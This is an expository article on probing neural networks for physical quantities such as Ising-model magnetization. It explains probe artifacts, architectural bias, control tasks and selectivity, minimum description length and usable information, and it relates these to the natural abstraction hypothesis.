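# Probe artifacts and architectural bias in tests of whether neural networks learn physical quantities

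## What is tested when a physical quantity is read out of a network?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds about its input. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives, using weights learned from examples. To probe the network, a researcher freezes the weights, records the numbers inside one layer, and fits a second, usually much smaller model, called the probe, to predict a quantity of interest from them. In physics this is often a textbook quantity, such as the magnetization of a magnet. If the probe predicts the quantity well, researchers often conclude that the network has learned it.

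That conclusion can be wrong. The good score may be a probe artifact, meaning that the probe computed the quantity itself. It may also come from an architectural bias, a preference for certain functions that is built into the network's design before any training. Physical systems are convenient for studying both problems because some have an exact formula for the quantity, and anyone can check how hard it is to compute from the raw data.

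### The Ising model

The running example here is the Ising model of a magnet. According to Quanta Magazine, the physicist Wilhelm Lenz asked a student, Ernst Ising, to work out whether a chain of tiny magnets, each affected only by its two neighbours, stays magnetized despite heat. The chain does not stay magnetized at any temperature, but a two-dimensional lattice does if it is cold enough.

Take a square lattice of 64 by 64 sites, so $N = 4096$. Each site $i$ carries a spin $s_i$, which is $+1$ (up) or $-1$ (down), and the edges wrap around so that every spin has four neighbours. The energy of a configuration $s$ is

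$$E(s) = -\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle} s_i s_j ,$$

where the sum runs over the 8192 pairs of neighbours and the strength of the coupling is set to 1. Neighbours that agree lower the energy. At temperature $T$ a configuration occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-E(s)/T}$, so cold lattices are mostly aligned and hot ones look random. On an infinite lattice the change from one phase to the other is sharp and happens at the critical temperature $T_c = 2/\ln(1+\sqrt{2}) \approx 2.269$. On a finite lattice it spreads over a range of temperatures around that value. The data for a network are configurations from a Monte Carlo simulation, which flips spins at random in such a way that each configuration turns up with the right probability, at a range of temperatures on both sides of $T_c$.

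The magnetization is the average spin,

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i .$$

An order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes the phases of a system, and textbooks usually name the magnetization $m$ as the order parameter of this model. On a finite lattice, however, the average of $m$ over many configurations is zero at every temperature, because flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged and so $s$ and $-s$ are equally probable. The absolute value $|m|$ does separate the phases. It is close to 1 in the cold lattice and falls to about 0.012 when the spins are completely random. In most systems, a suitable order parameter is harder to find. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) calls choosing a correct one among the hardest steps in analysing a model, and this difficulty is a large part of why physicists hope that networks might find order parameters.

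Both $m$ and $|m|$ are also collective variables, which are single numbers that summarise a system's large-scale state and are computed from many microscopic variables. Chemists use collective variables for molecules too. *Differentiable free energy surface* (2026) describes alanine dipeptide, a small molecule used as a standard test case, by the 39 coordinates of 13 atoms, but two twist angles along its backbone dominate its collective behaviour. *GPU-MetaD* (2025) locates the molecule's stable shapes by those two angles alone. In one shape, they are near −60° and −40°.

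Coarse-graining replaces many microscopic variables with fewer that keep what matters at larger scales. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as eliminating variables finer than a chosen resolution, for example by averaging. Dividing the lattice of 4096 spins into 8 by 8 blocks and replacing each block with its mean spin leaves 64 numbers, whose average is $m$. These block means do not determine the energy, because it depends on which neighbouring spins agree.

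### Activations, probes and R²

The simplest kind of layer computes $h = \phi(Ws + b)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of constants, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. A common choice of $\phi$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes $h$ as its input, and so on. The numbers in $h$ for a given input are the layer's activations.

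A linear probe predicts the target $y$ (say, $|m|$) as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $\hat y = w\cdot h + c$. Ridge regression is the usual way to fit it. Given $n$ configurations with activations $h^{(k)}$ and known targets $y^{(k)}$, it chooses $w$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(y^{(k)} - w\cdot h^{(k)} - c\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the activations and targets are centred to have zero mean, and the activations are the rows of a matrix $H$, the solution is $w = (H^{T}H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^{T}y$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares.

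The score has to come from held-out data, configurations that played no part in the fit. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives the reason in a formula. For least squares with $p$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the target, the average squared error is $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$ on the data used for fitting and $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$ on new data. With all 4096 spins as inputs and ten times as many configurations, the fit looks about 10% better than the noise allows and is in truth about 10% worse. On held-out data one then computes

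$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y^{(k)} - \hat y^{(k)})^2}{\sum_k (y^{(k)} - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean of the targets. This is the share of the variance that the probe explains: 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the mean, and below 0 for a worse one. A quantity is decodable from a layer if a stated kind of probe predicts it on held-out data.

$R^2$ measures a probe's error relative to the spread of the target, so it depends on the sample. When the sample includes configurations from both cold and hot lattices, much of the variation in $|m|$ is between temperatures. A probe that picks up only the temperature will then score well for both $|m|$ and the energy.

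### What a linear probe gets from the raw spins

To judge what a network adds, it helps to know how well the same probe does without one. A linear probe on the raw spins can reach an $R^2$ of 1 for $m$, because $m$ is by definition a linear function of the spins, with every weight equal to $1/N$ and a constant of zero. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (Weinmann and Klopotek, 2026) makes the same point about networks that learn to reconstruct Ising configurations, in that reproducing the average of a configuration requires only the simplest conceivable linear model.

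For the energy and for $|m|$ the same probe gets nothing. Both are even, meaning that they have the same value for $s$ and for $-s$. Suppose the sample is symmetric, so that $s$ and $-s$ are equally likely, and let $y$ be any even quantity. Then each spin has mean zero, and since swapping $s$ for $-s$ changes no average,

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i\, y(s)] = \mathbb{E}[(-s_i)\, y(-s)] = -\,\mathbb{E}[s_i\, y(s)] .$$

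A number equal to its own negative is zero. Every spin is therefore uncorrelated with $y$, and so is every weighted sum of spins. The expected squared error of a linear probe splits into three parts,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot s - c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(w\cdot s) + (\mathbb{E}[y] - c)^2 ,$$

and the probe can do no better than to set its weights to zero and its constant to the mean of $y$. That leaves an error of $\mathrm{Var}(y)$, which is an $R^2$ of exactly zero. With a finite sample the fitted weights chase accidents in the data, and the held-out score will usually come out slightly negative.

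The argument requires a symmetric sample, which simulations do not automatically produce. At low temperature, a lattice that starts mostly up stays mostly up for a very long time, so Weinmann and Klopotek started their simulations from many different seeds. If all the low-temperature configurations in a data set point up, $m$ and $|m|$ coincide wherever $|m|$ is large, and a linear probe on raw spins may score close to 1 for $|m|$. Adding the flipped copy of every configuration to the data removes the problem.

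A very small amount of nonlinearity is enough to change the result. Two ReLU units give $|m|$ exactly, since $|m| = \mathrm{ReLU}(m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m)$. The energy needs products of neighbouring spins, which are also easy to compute because $s_i s_j = |s_i + s_j| - 1$ for spins of $\pm1$. A linear model that receives these products as inputs can fit the energy without a network. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* demonstrates this for a one-dimensional Ising chain, with the products of all pairs of spins as inputs. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the regression identified the nearest-neighbour pairs, the only ones in the true energy.

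A linear probe recovers $m$ perfectly from the input spins, so a perfect score on the activations is no improvement. A high score for $|m|$ or the energy shows that the network transformed the spins nonlinearly before the probe, but not that training caused this.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Such scores are also of interest outside physics. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learners arrive at the same high-level summaries of the world, and that most human concepts are summaries of this kind. Such a summary keeps only the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. For example, to predict what a gas will do to a piston, one needs the gas's pressure and volume, but not the position of each molecule.

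*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, splits the hypothesis into three claims: the world abstracts well, meaning that the information relevant far from a system has far fewer dimensions than the system itself; humans use these low-dimensional summaries in thought and language; and a wide variety of cognitive architectures converge on them. The post also discusses John Maxwell's distinction between a "unique" version, in which there is one definitive abstraction for humans and machines, and a weaker "useful" version, in which different minds may draw differently from a limited stock of good abstractions. If either version holds, it should be easier to find human concepts inside an AI system and to point the system at them.

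The claim about convergence is hard to test on a concept like "tree", for which nobody has a formula. Magnetization in the Ising model does have one, and physicists settled on it long before anyone trained a network on spins. It reduces 4096 variables to one and still describes much of the system's large-scale behavior. If a network that never received $m$ or $|m|$ as a target still encodes it in its activations, the network seems to have arrived at the same summary as physicists.

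*Atom as an Agent* (2026) reports a method that learned a single coordinate from configurations of a 32 by 32 lattice at 13 temperatures, without phase labels or the magnetization. A nonlinear function of the magnetization, fitted on 1300 test configurations, then explained 99.4% of the variance of that coordinate on 1300 others. A function of one variable has little capacity to create a relationship that the coordinate does not already have. But the coordinate follows the direction of the largest collective fluctuation in the data, and in the raw spins of a ferromagnet that direction gives equal weight to every site. Principal component analysis, a linear method that finds the direction of greatest variance, should also find it. The result is therefore good evidence that magnetization stands out in the data, but weaker evidence about what learners do in general.

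### Rival explanations of a high score

A high $R^2$ on the activations has at least four possible explanations, which can each account for part of the same score.

The network may have learned to compute the quantity during training, which is plausible when the quantity helps with the task. *Phase Transition Study meets Machine Learning* (Ma, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reviews early work in which a network learned to classify Ising configurations as coming from below or above $T_c$. The temperature at which its two outputs crossed, extrapolated to an infinite lattice, gave a critical temperature of 2.266 ± 0.002. For configurations from a triangular lattice, the same network gave 3.65 ± 0.01. Both estimates agree with theory. A network that computed something like $|m|$ would behave this way, since $|m|$ has the same definition on any lattice.

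The probe may have computed the quantity. A probe with hidden layers of its own can form $|m|$ from any activations that preserve the spins, and even a linear probe with thousands of weights has a good deal of freedom. (Selectivity, the probe's score on the real target minus its score on a made-up one, is meant to measure this.)

The input may already have contained the quantity, as the raw spins contain $m$. A layer that does not discard this information passes it on, whatever the network was trained to do.

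The quantity may instead come from the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the lattice, and many such networks then average the results over all positions. Magnetization is also an average over the lattice, so a network of this kind comes close to computing it even with random weights.

These explanations have different consequences for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the probe computed the quantity itself, the result is not evidence about the network. If the architecture produced it, several networks may agree because their designers made the same choice. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists reasons researchers have given for expecting networks to converge, including that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards simple representations, and that fewer representations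 remain available as a network has to serve more tasks. Both reasons concern training, so a quantity that is present before training supports neither. As a defender of the hypothesis might point out, a summary so easy to get that even a random network contains it does seem natural. This is a point about the data, and it supports the claim that the world abstracts well but not the claim that learners converge.

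### Present, produced by training, used

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "learned" for three separate findings. A quantity is *present* in a layer if a stated probe can decode it from that layer on held-out data. It is *produced by training* if the probe decodes it better from the trained network than from either the input or the same architecture with random weights. It is *used* if changing it inside the network changes the output accordingly.

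A probe score on its own tests only whether information about a quantity is present in a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, accepts probing as a way to establish that information is present but rejects it as evidence that the model relies on it, because activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, a network trained to predict the energy of an Ising model has no use for the sign of $m$, because the correct answer is the same for $s$ and $-s$. Yet a wide first layer will probably retain that sign, and a probe will find it there.

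The opposite combination also occurs. If a hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, and only the output layer is trained to tell the phases apart, the network may well depend on $|m|$ even though training never changed the layer where a probe finds it.

Evidence that a network uses a quantity has to come from the network's own computation. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, provided some of this evidence without fitting a probe to a known target. They rewrote the function a trained network used to separate the phases as a simple function of its input, and read the order parameter off the result. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), they shrank the network step by step until its performance dropped, so that it could pick up only a few correlations in the data, and then recovered the formula by polynomial regression.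 A more direct test is to intervene on the network. *Data-driven assessment of spectral modes in restricted Boltzmann machines for magnetization reconstruction* (2026) alters individual components of the weight matrices in 100 small generative networks trained on Ising configurations, and measures how the error in the reconstructed magnetization changes.

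## Can the probe compute the quantity by itself?

A probe is itself a trained model, so part of its score may come from its own training. If it has many weights and few training samples, it can fit chance patterns in the data. Given enough samples, it can also learn to compute a quantity from activations that encode only the variables needed to calculate it. Testing on held-out data reveals the first problem but not the second, because a correct rule also works on new data.

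### Fitting noise

Suppose a researcher records 512 activations for each of 200 configurations and labels each configuration $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. To fit these labels exactly, a linear probe has to satisfy 200 equations with 512 unknown weights. If the 200 activation vectors are linearly independent, infinitely many solutions exist for any coin tosses. The $R^2$ on the training set is therefore 1, as it would be for the magnetization.

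Least squares software usually returns whichever of these solutions has the smallest weights, $w = H^{T}(HH^{T})^{-1}y$. If the activations are independent standard normal numbers, the expected squared length of $w$ is $n/(p-n-1) = 200/311 \approx 0.64$. On a new configuration, the prediction is independent of the label, so its variance adds to the label's variance of 1. The squared error is about 1.64 and the held-out $R^2$ is about $-0.64$. A strong ridge penalty shrinks the weights and raises the held-out $R^2$ towards zero, but not above it. More data also help, because with 20,000 configurations the same probe would reach a training $R^2$ of only about 0.026.

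The held-out configurations have to be new. Successive snapshots from a Monte Carlo run resemble each other, so a random split leaves near-copies of the test configurations in the training set. A flexible probe can then score well by memorising those near-copies. This problem is unavoidable in research on language, because the same words turn up in any two samples of text, and the standard remedy comes from that field.

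### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Probes could predict from this vector which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had, with about 97% accuracy. But a probe could reach most of that accuracy by learning to identify each word and output its usual tag.

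To measure how much a probe can do by remembering, Hewitt and Liang gave it made-up tags. For each distinct word in the vocabulary they drew one tag at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and attached it to every occurrence of that word in both the training and the test data. The labels are random, so nothing in ELMo's training could have prepared it for them. They also have structure, since a word always keeps its label, so a probe that memorises the list will do well on held-out sentences. Its accuracy can approach the share of test words that also occur in the training data. Selectivity is the difference

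$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang ran the comparison on ELMo's two context-dependent layers and on an untrained layer, which had random weights but received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The results, in percent, were:

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
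| ELMo layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| ELMo layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo layer 2 | one hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained layer | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained layer | one hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On ELMo's layer 1, adding a hidden layer of 1000 units raised the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the made-up ones, though even the linear probe memorised a good deal. The larger probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, since it does nearly as well on the made-up tags.

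With the one-hidden-layer probe, the untrained layer slightly beats ELMo's layer 2 on real tags, so accuracy alone would suggest that training contributed nothing. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the untrained layer, so the probe can use memorised tags there but has to rely more on something ELMo learned when it reads layer 2.

Smaller probes were more selective and almost as accurate. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not improve selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, greater selectivity came with a larger loss of accuracy. A bilinear probe (the analogue of a linear probe for pairs of words) reached 89.0% accuracy with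 a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about grammar, so the more flexible probe may be worth using despite its lower selectivity.

### Description length

Selectivity depends heavily on the size of the probe, which the researcher has to choose. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that takes the effort of learning into account. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$. Only the sender has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. A label to which both sides assign probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a good probe makes the labels cheap to send. The receiver does not have the trained probe,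 however, and in the *online code* both sides train it as the labels arrive:

1. They agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and random seed, and the points $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ at which the data divide into blocks.
2. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any model. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and the sender encodes the next block with its predicted probabilities.
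4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until the last block has gone through.

The total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{k=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_k\mid h_k)},$$

where $q_{j-1}(y_k\mid h_k)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to label $y_k$ after training on the first $t_{j-1}$ labels. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time. Their training set had about 950,000 words, so the first block held some 950 labels at 5.5 bits each. A probe that finds a rule in those few examples makes almost everything after them cheap. One that has to memorise keeps paying as new words appear.

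Linear regression shows how learning the weights lengthens the code. After $t$ examples, a least squares probe with $p$ weights has an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2(1+p/t)$ on new data. If the code assumes normally distributed errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the excess error adds $p/(2t\ln 2)$ bits per label, and summing from $t=p$ to $t=n$ gives roughly $\tfrac{p}{2}\log_2(n/p)$ bits. For 20,000 configurations, this is about 1,350 bits with 512 weights and about 55 bits with 10. A quantity that a probe can read from a few activations therefore has a shorter code than one spread over hundreds, even if the final $R^2$ is the same.

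Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1000 units. Layer 0 in their results consists of ELMo's word vectors before they include any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
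| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the made-up tags than for the real ones. This is probably because a made-up tag depends only on the word, which layer 0 identifies, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. Code length gives the opposite ranking because the probe needs far more examples to memorise a random list than to learn what nouns have in common. Across ten probe settings, accuracy at layer 0 ranked the made-up tags above the real ones in eight, and code length did so in none.

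They also tried a *variational code*, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Training under this code prunes units the probe doesn't need. In the probe on layer 1, the two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

Code length also depends on the researcher's choice of probe architecture and training procedure, and it grows with the number of labels. A code length in kilobits is therefore meaningful only when compared with another from the same set-up.

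### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole attempt to separate what the probe does from what the network does. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between a quantity $y$ and the activations $h$,

$$I(y;h) = H(y) - H(y\mid h).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the average number of bits needed to state $y$, and $H(y\mid h)$ is the number still needed by someone who has $h$ and unlimited means of computation. A probe that assigns probabilities $q(y\mid h)$ has an average cost per label, its cross-entropy, of

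$$H_q(y\mid h) = H(y\mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\big].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $H(y) - H_q(y\mid h)$ can only underestimate the mutual information, and a better probe underestimates it less. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, and it is meaningless to ask whether the probe "learned the task".

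The argument then turns against probing itself. The activations are a function of the input, $h=f(s)$, and anyone who has $s$ can compute $h$. By the data-processing inequality,

$$I(y;f(s)) \le I(y;s).$$

If $f$ never maps two different inputs to the same activations, $s$ is also a function of $h$, so the inequality holds in both directions and the two sides are equal. A perfect probe would therefore give the same score for the raw input, a trained layer and a random layer, as long as the layers lose no information. The score would depend only on the data, so it couldn't be used to learn anything about the network.

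An Ising lattice gives an extreme case. Suppose a single unit with random real weights $w$ computes $a = w\cdot s$ from the spin configuration $s$. Two different configurations give the same $a$ only if the weights satisfy an exact linear equation, which has probability zero. The number $a$ therefore identifies each of the $2^{4096}$ configurations, and its mutual information with the magnetization is as high as it can be, even though nobody could read the magnetization off $a$ in practice. This argument assumes unlimited numerical precision, as Pimentel and colleagues also do.

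Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT, another language model, on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, left 0.39. In six of the languages, though, BERT's vectors left more uncertainty than fastText's. BERT's vectors cannot actually contain less information about the tags, because each one determines the word and hence its fastText vector. They attributed these cases to the difficulty of training the probes on finite data. So even with the best of 50 probes, their measurements partly reflected how hard the information was to extract, and they recommended that future work define "ease of extraction" properly.

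### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already published a suitable definition. They start from a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes, each of which turns an input $x$ into a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the values of $y$. Every set must include predictors that ignore the input. The uncertainty that remains for this set is

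$$H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

and the usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the reduction that the input brings about,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(x\to y) = H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid x),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is the mutual information again. For a smaller set, the data-processing inequality fails, and computation can create usable information. An encrypted message holds all the information of the plain text, but a reader without the key can use it only after someone has decrypted it.

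For linear probes, usable information is closely related to the familiar $R^2$. Let $\mathcal V$ contain the normal distributions with variance $\tfrac12$ whose mean is a linear function of $x$, or a constant when there is no input. Then $-\log f[x](y)$ equals $(y-\hat y)^2$ plus a constant that cancels, so

$$I_{\mathcal V}(x\to y) = \mathrm{Var}(y) - \min\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

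In a symmetric sample of Ising configurations, the raw spins carry no linearly usable information about $|m|$, but two ReLU units are enough to raise this information to its maximum, $\mathrm{Var}(|m|)$. The spins already carry the maximum linearly usable information about $m$ itself. The random unit $a$ carries almost none about $m$, since a linear probe on $a$ explains on average 1/4096 of the variance of $m$ when the spins are independent.

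Xu and colleagues also bounded the error of estimating usable information from a sample of size $n$. For linear probes with bounded weights, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The general bound grows with the Rademacher complexity of the set $\mathcal V$, which measures how well its members can fit random signs. The coin-toss probe, with 512 weights and 200 samples, is an example of a probe that can fit random signs well.

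Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used the definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accepted the theorem but concluded from it that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate. They also extended the definition to measure what a layer adds to a baseline. One probe receives the baseline and the layer's activations, another receives only the baseline, and the researcher subtracts the second probe's score from the first's. Part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the deeper layers of the language model RoBERTa. Conditioning on the input word vectors showed that only the part those vectors already supplied was fading.

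How easy it is to extract a quantity can also depend on the amount of data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a mutual information for an observer with a limited number of examples, and this version also need not obey the data-processing inequality.

### Simple or expressive probes

When information means usable information, the choice of probe is part of the claim. "A linear probe finds $|m|$ in layer 2" and "a probe with a hidden layer finds $|m|$ in layer 2" are different statements about the layer, and there is no single correct probe that would decide between them.

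The usual argument for linear probes is that they find what is easy to extract. They also match how networks compute, since each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations before it applies its nonlinearity, so a linear probe reads what one such unit could receive. But a network may store a quantity in a curved form that no linear probe can recover. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a proposal to report results for a range of probes, from simple to complex, instead of for one.

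Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake their linear probe made less often. They suspected that the nonlinear probe had picked up separate signs of plurality and of being a name, and had combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the nonlinear probe was more accurate overall, so a researcher who used it would misread the network less often. This holds if the aim is to find out what can be inferred from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's worry still applies to a researcher who wants to find out which distinctions the network has already drawn, because the probe may be drawing them itself.

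If a probe is extremely flexible, its results are meaningless. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that even a randomly initialised network can be made to fit a proposed explanation of what it computes, if the map between its internal states and the explanation is allowed to be complex enough.

### How far a control score measures the probe

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, resetting all of the language model's weights to random values should not change the probe's score on that task. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this with GPT-2, and the score fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with a hidden layer and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe.

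The assumption is therefore false as stated. To attach a made-up tag to a word, the probe has to recognise the word, and the activations determine how easy that is. The same dependence appears in Hewitt and Liang's results, where the linear probe's control score was 75.7% on the untrained layer and 65.2% on ELMo's layer 2. Untrained activations gave the higher control score for ELMo but the lower one for GPT-2, probably because the untrained ELMo layer still received trained word vectors, while everything in the untrained GPT-2 was random.

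The 2020 analysis by Zhu and Rudzicz helps to say what selectivity does measure. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises it, they split a probe's cross-entropy into the entropy of the labels, the mutual information and the probe's error:

$$H_q(y\mid h) = H(y) - I(y;h) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}].$$

Suppose the real and control targets are both functions of the input and have the same entropy, and the layer preserves the input. Then $I(y;h) = H(y)$ for both targets, the first two terms cancel, and the difference between the two cross-entropies equals the difference between their error terms. This difference measures how much harder the control function is than the real one for this probe to fit, given these activations and this amount of data.

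Under this interpretation, a control task still serves its main purpose. If a probe scores nearly as well on made-up labels as on the real quantity, the real score is poor evidence that the layer represents the quantity. Comparisons of selectivity between layers or networks are less reliable. ELMo's layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective than layer 1 only because its control score is 6 points lower; its accuracy on real tags is also lower, by 0.6 points. Layer 2 may represent parts of speech better, or it may only make words harder to recognise. Readers can see where a difference in selectivity comes from only if a study reports both scores.

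### Use in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks are still recommended practice. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report them, use the least expressive probe that will do, and consider description length. But their definition requires only random labels, and many recent controls also omit the structure that let a memorising probe succeed on held-out data.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each question in a benchmark a random answer from A to D. If each question appears in only one part of the data split, no probe of any size can predict these answers better than chance for held-out questions, so selectivity is accuracy minus chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) says its shuffled labels test whether the score depends on the match between labels and activations, or could come from the balance of labels and the fitting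 procedure alone. This check is useful, but it does not measure what the probe could compute.

Other studies design the control around a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed states in a language model's step-by-step reasoning. A probe could do this partly from a state's position in the chain, because some positions succeed more often than others. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Probes are scored by the probability that they rank a random successful state above a random failed one. Against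 the shuffled labels, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, with means of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, so they were using more than position.

A control score is an estimate, so subtracting it from a probe's score carries its error into the result. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen test questions during training, and subtracted a baseline for surface differences between the two sets of text being compared. When Braun re-estimated this baseline with different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution used for the significance test. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the one significant result from $0.0075$ to $0.0745$.

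Description length and usable information also have uses outside probing. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies the online code to the predictive information a model absorbs in training, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares networks by the information a given set of predictors can use.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, argues that control tasks don't suit its target because they guard against memorised links between words and labels, counting offers no such links, and a linear probe has little capacity to memorise anyway. But the probe could still compute the count itself, since a count is a sum and a linear probe can add up letters if the activations encode them separately. The same problem arises with the magnetization $m$.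 Given enough data, a linear probe trained on the raw spins scores 1 for $m$ and about 0 for shuffled labels, so its selectivity is 1 with no network involved.

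## Which control task suits a physical quantity?

Made-up tags work as a control in language because the same words recur in the test sentences. Spin configurations almost never recur. The 64 by 64 lattice has $2^{4096}$ of them, and a simulation near $T_c$ will not produce the same one twice. Very cold lattices are an exception. Reversing one spin in an aligned lattice raises its energy by 8, so at $T=1$ each spin opposes the rest with a probability of about $e^{-8}$, and about a quarter of the simulated configurations are fully aligned.

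### Why shuffled labels are a weak control

If each configuration gets its own random label, or a researcher shuffles the true labels among the configurations, the expected held-out $R^2$ is at most about zero, as with the coin-toss labels. This is true whether the probe is linear or has a million weights. Because every probe passes, the control cannot distinguish a simple probe from one that computes the quantity itself.

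*RigidBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well video generators handle moving objects, uses probes to predict an object's position from the activations of the video model Wan 2.2. As a separate baseline, it resets the weights of the model's main network to random values, keeping only the trained encoder that compresses the video beforehand. Averaged over layers and noise levels, a linear probe on the random network has an $R^2$ of 0.388, and a probe with a hidden layer has 0.769. With shuffled labels, the scores are −0.007 and −0.011. The nonlinear probe therefore has a selectivity of 0.78 on a network with random weights, higher than the linear probe's 0.715 on the pretrained model. The random-network baseline is much more informative than the shuffled labels.

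The probes in *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image generators, could fit random labels on the training set but scored at chance on held-out images. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences and found control accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the baseline on a task about odd and even counts. These controls mainly help catch mistakes such as testing on the training data.

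### Random targets with the same smoothness

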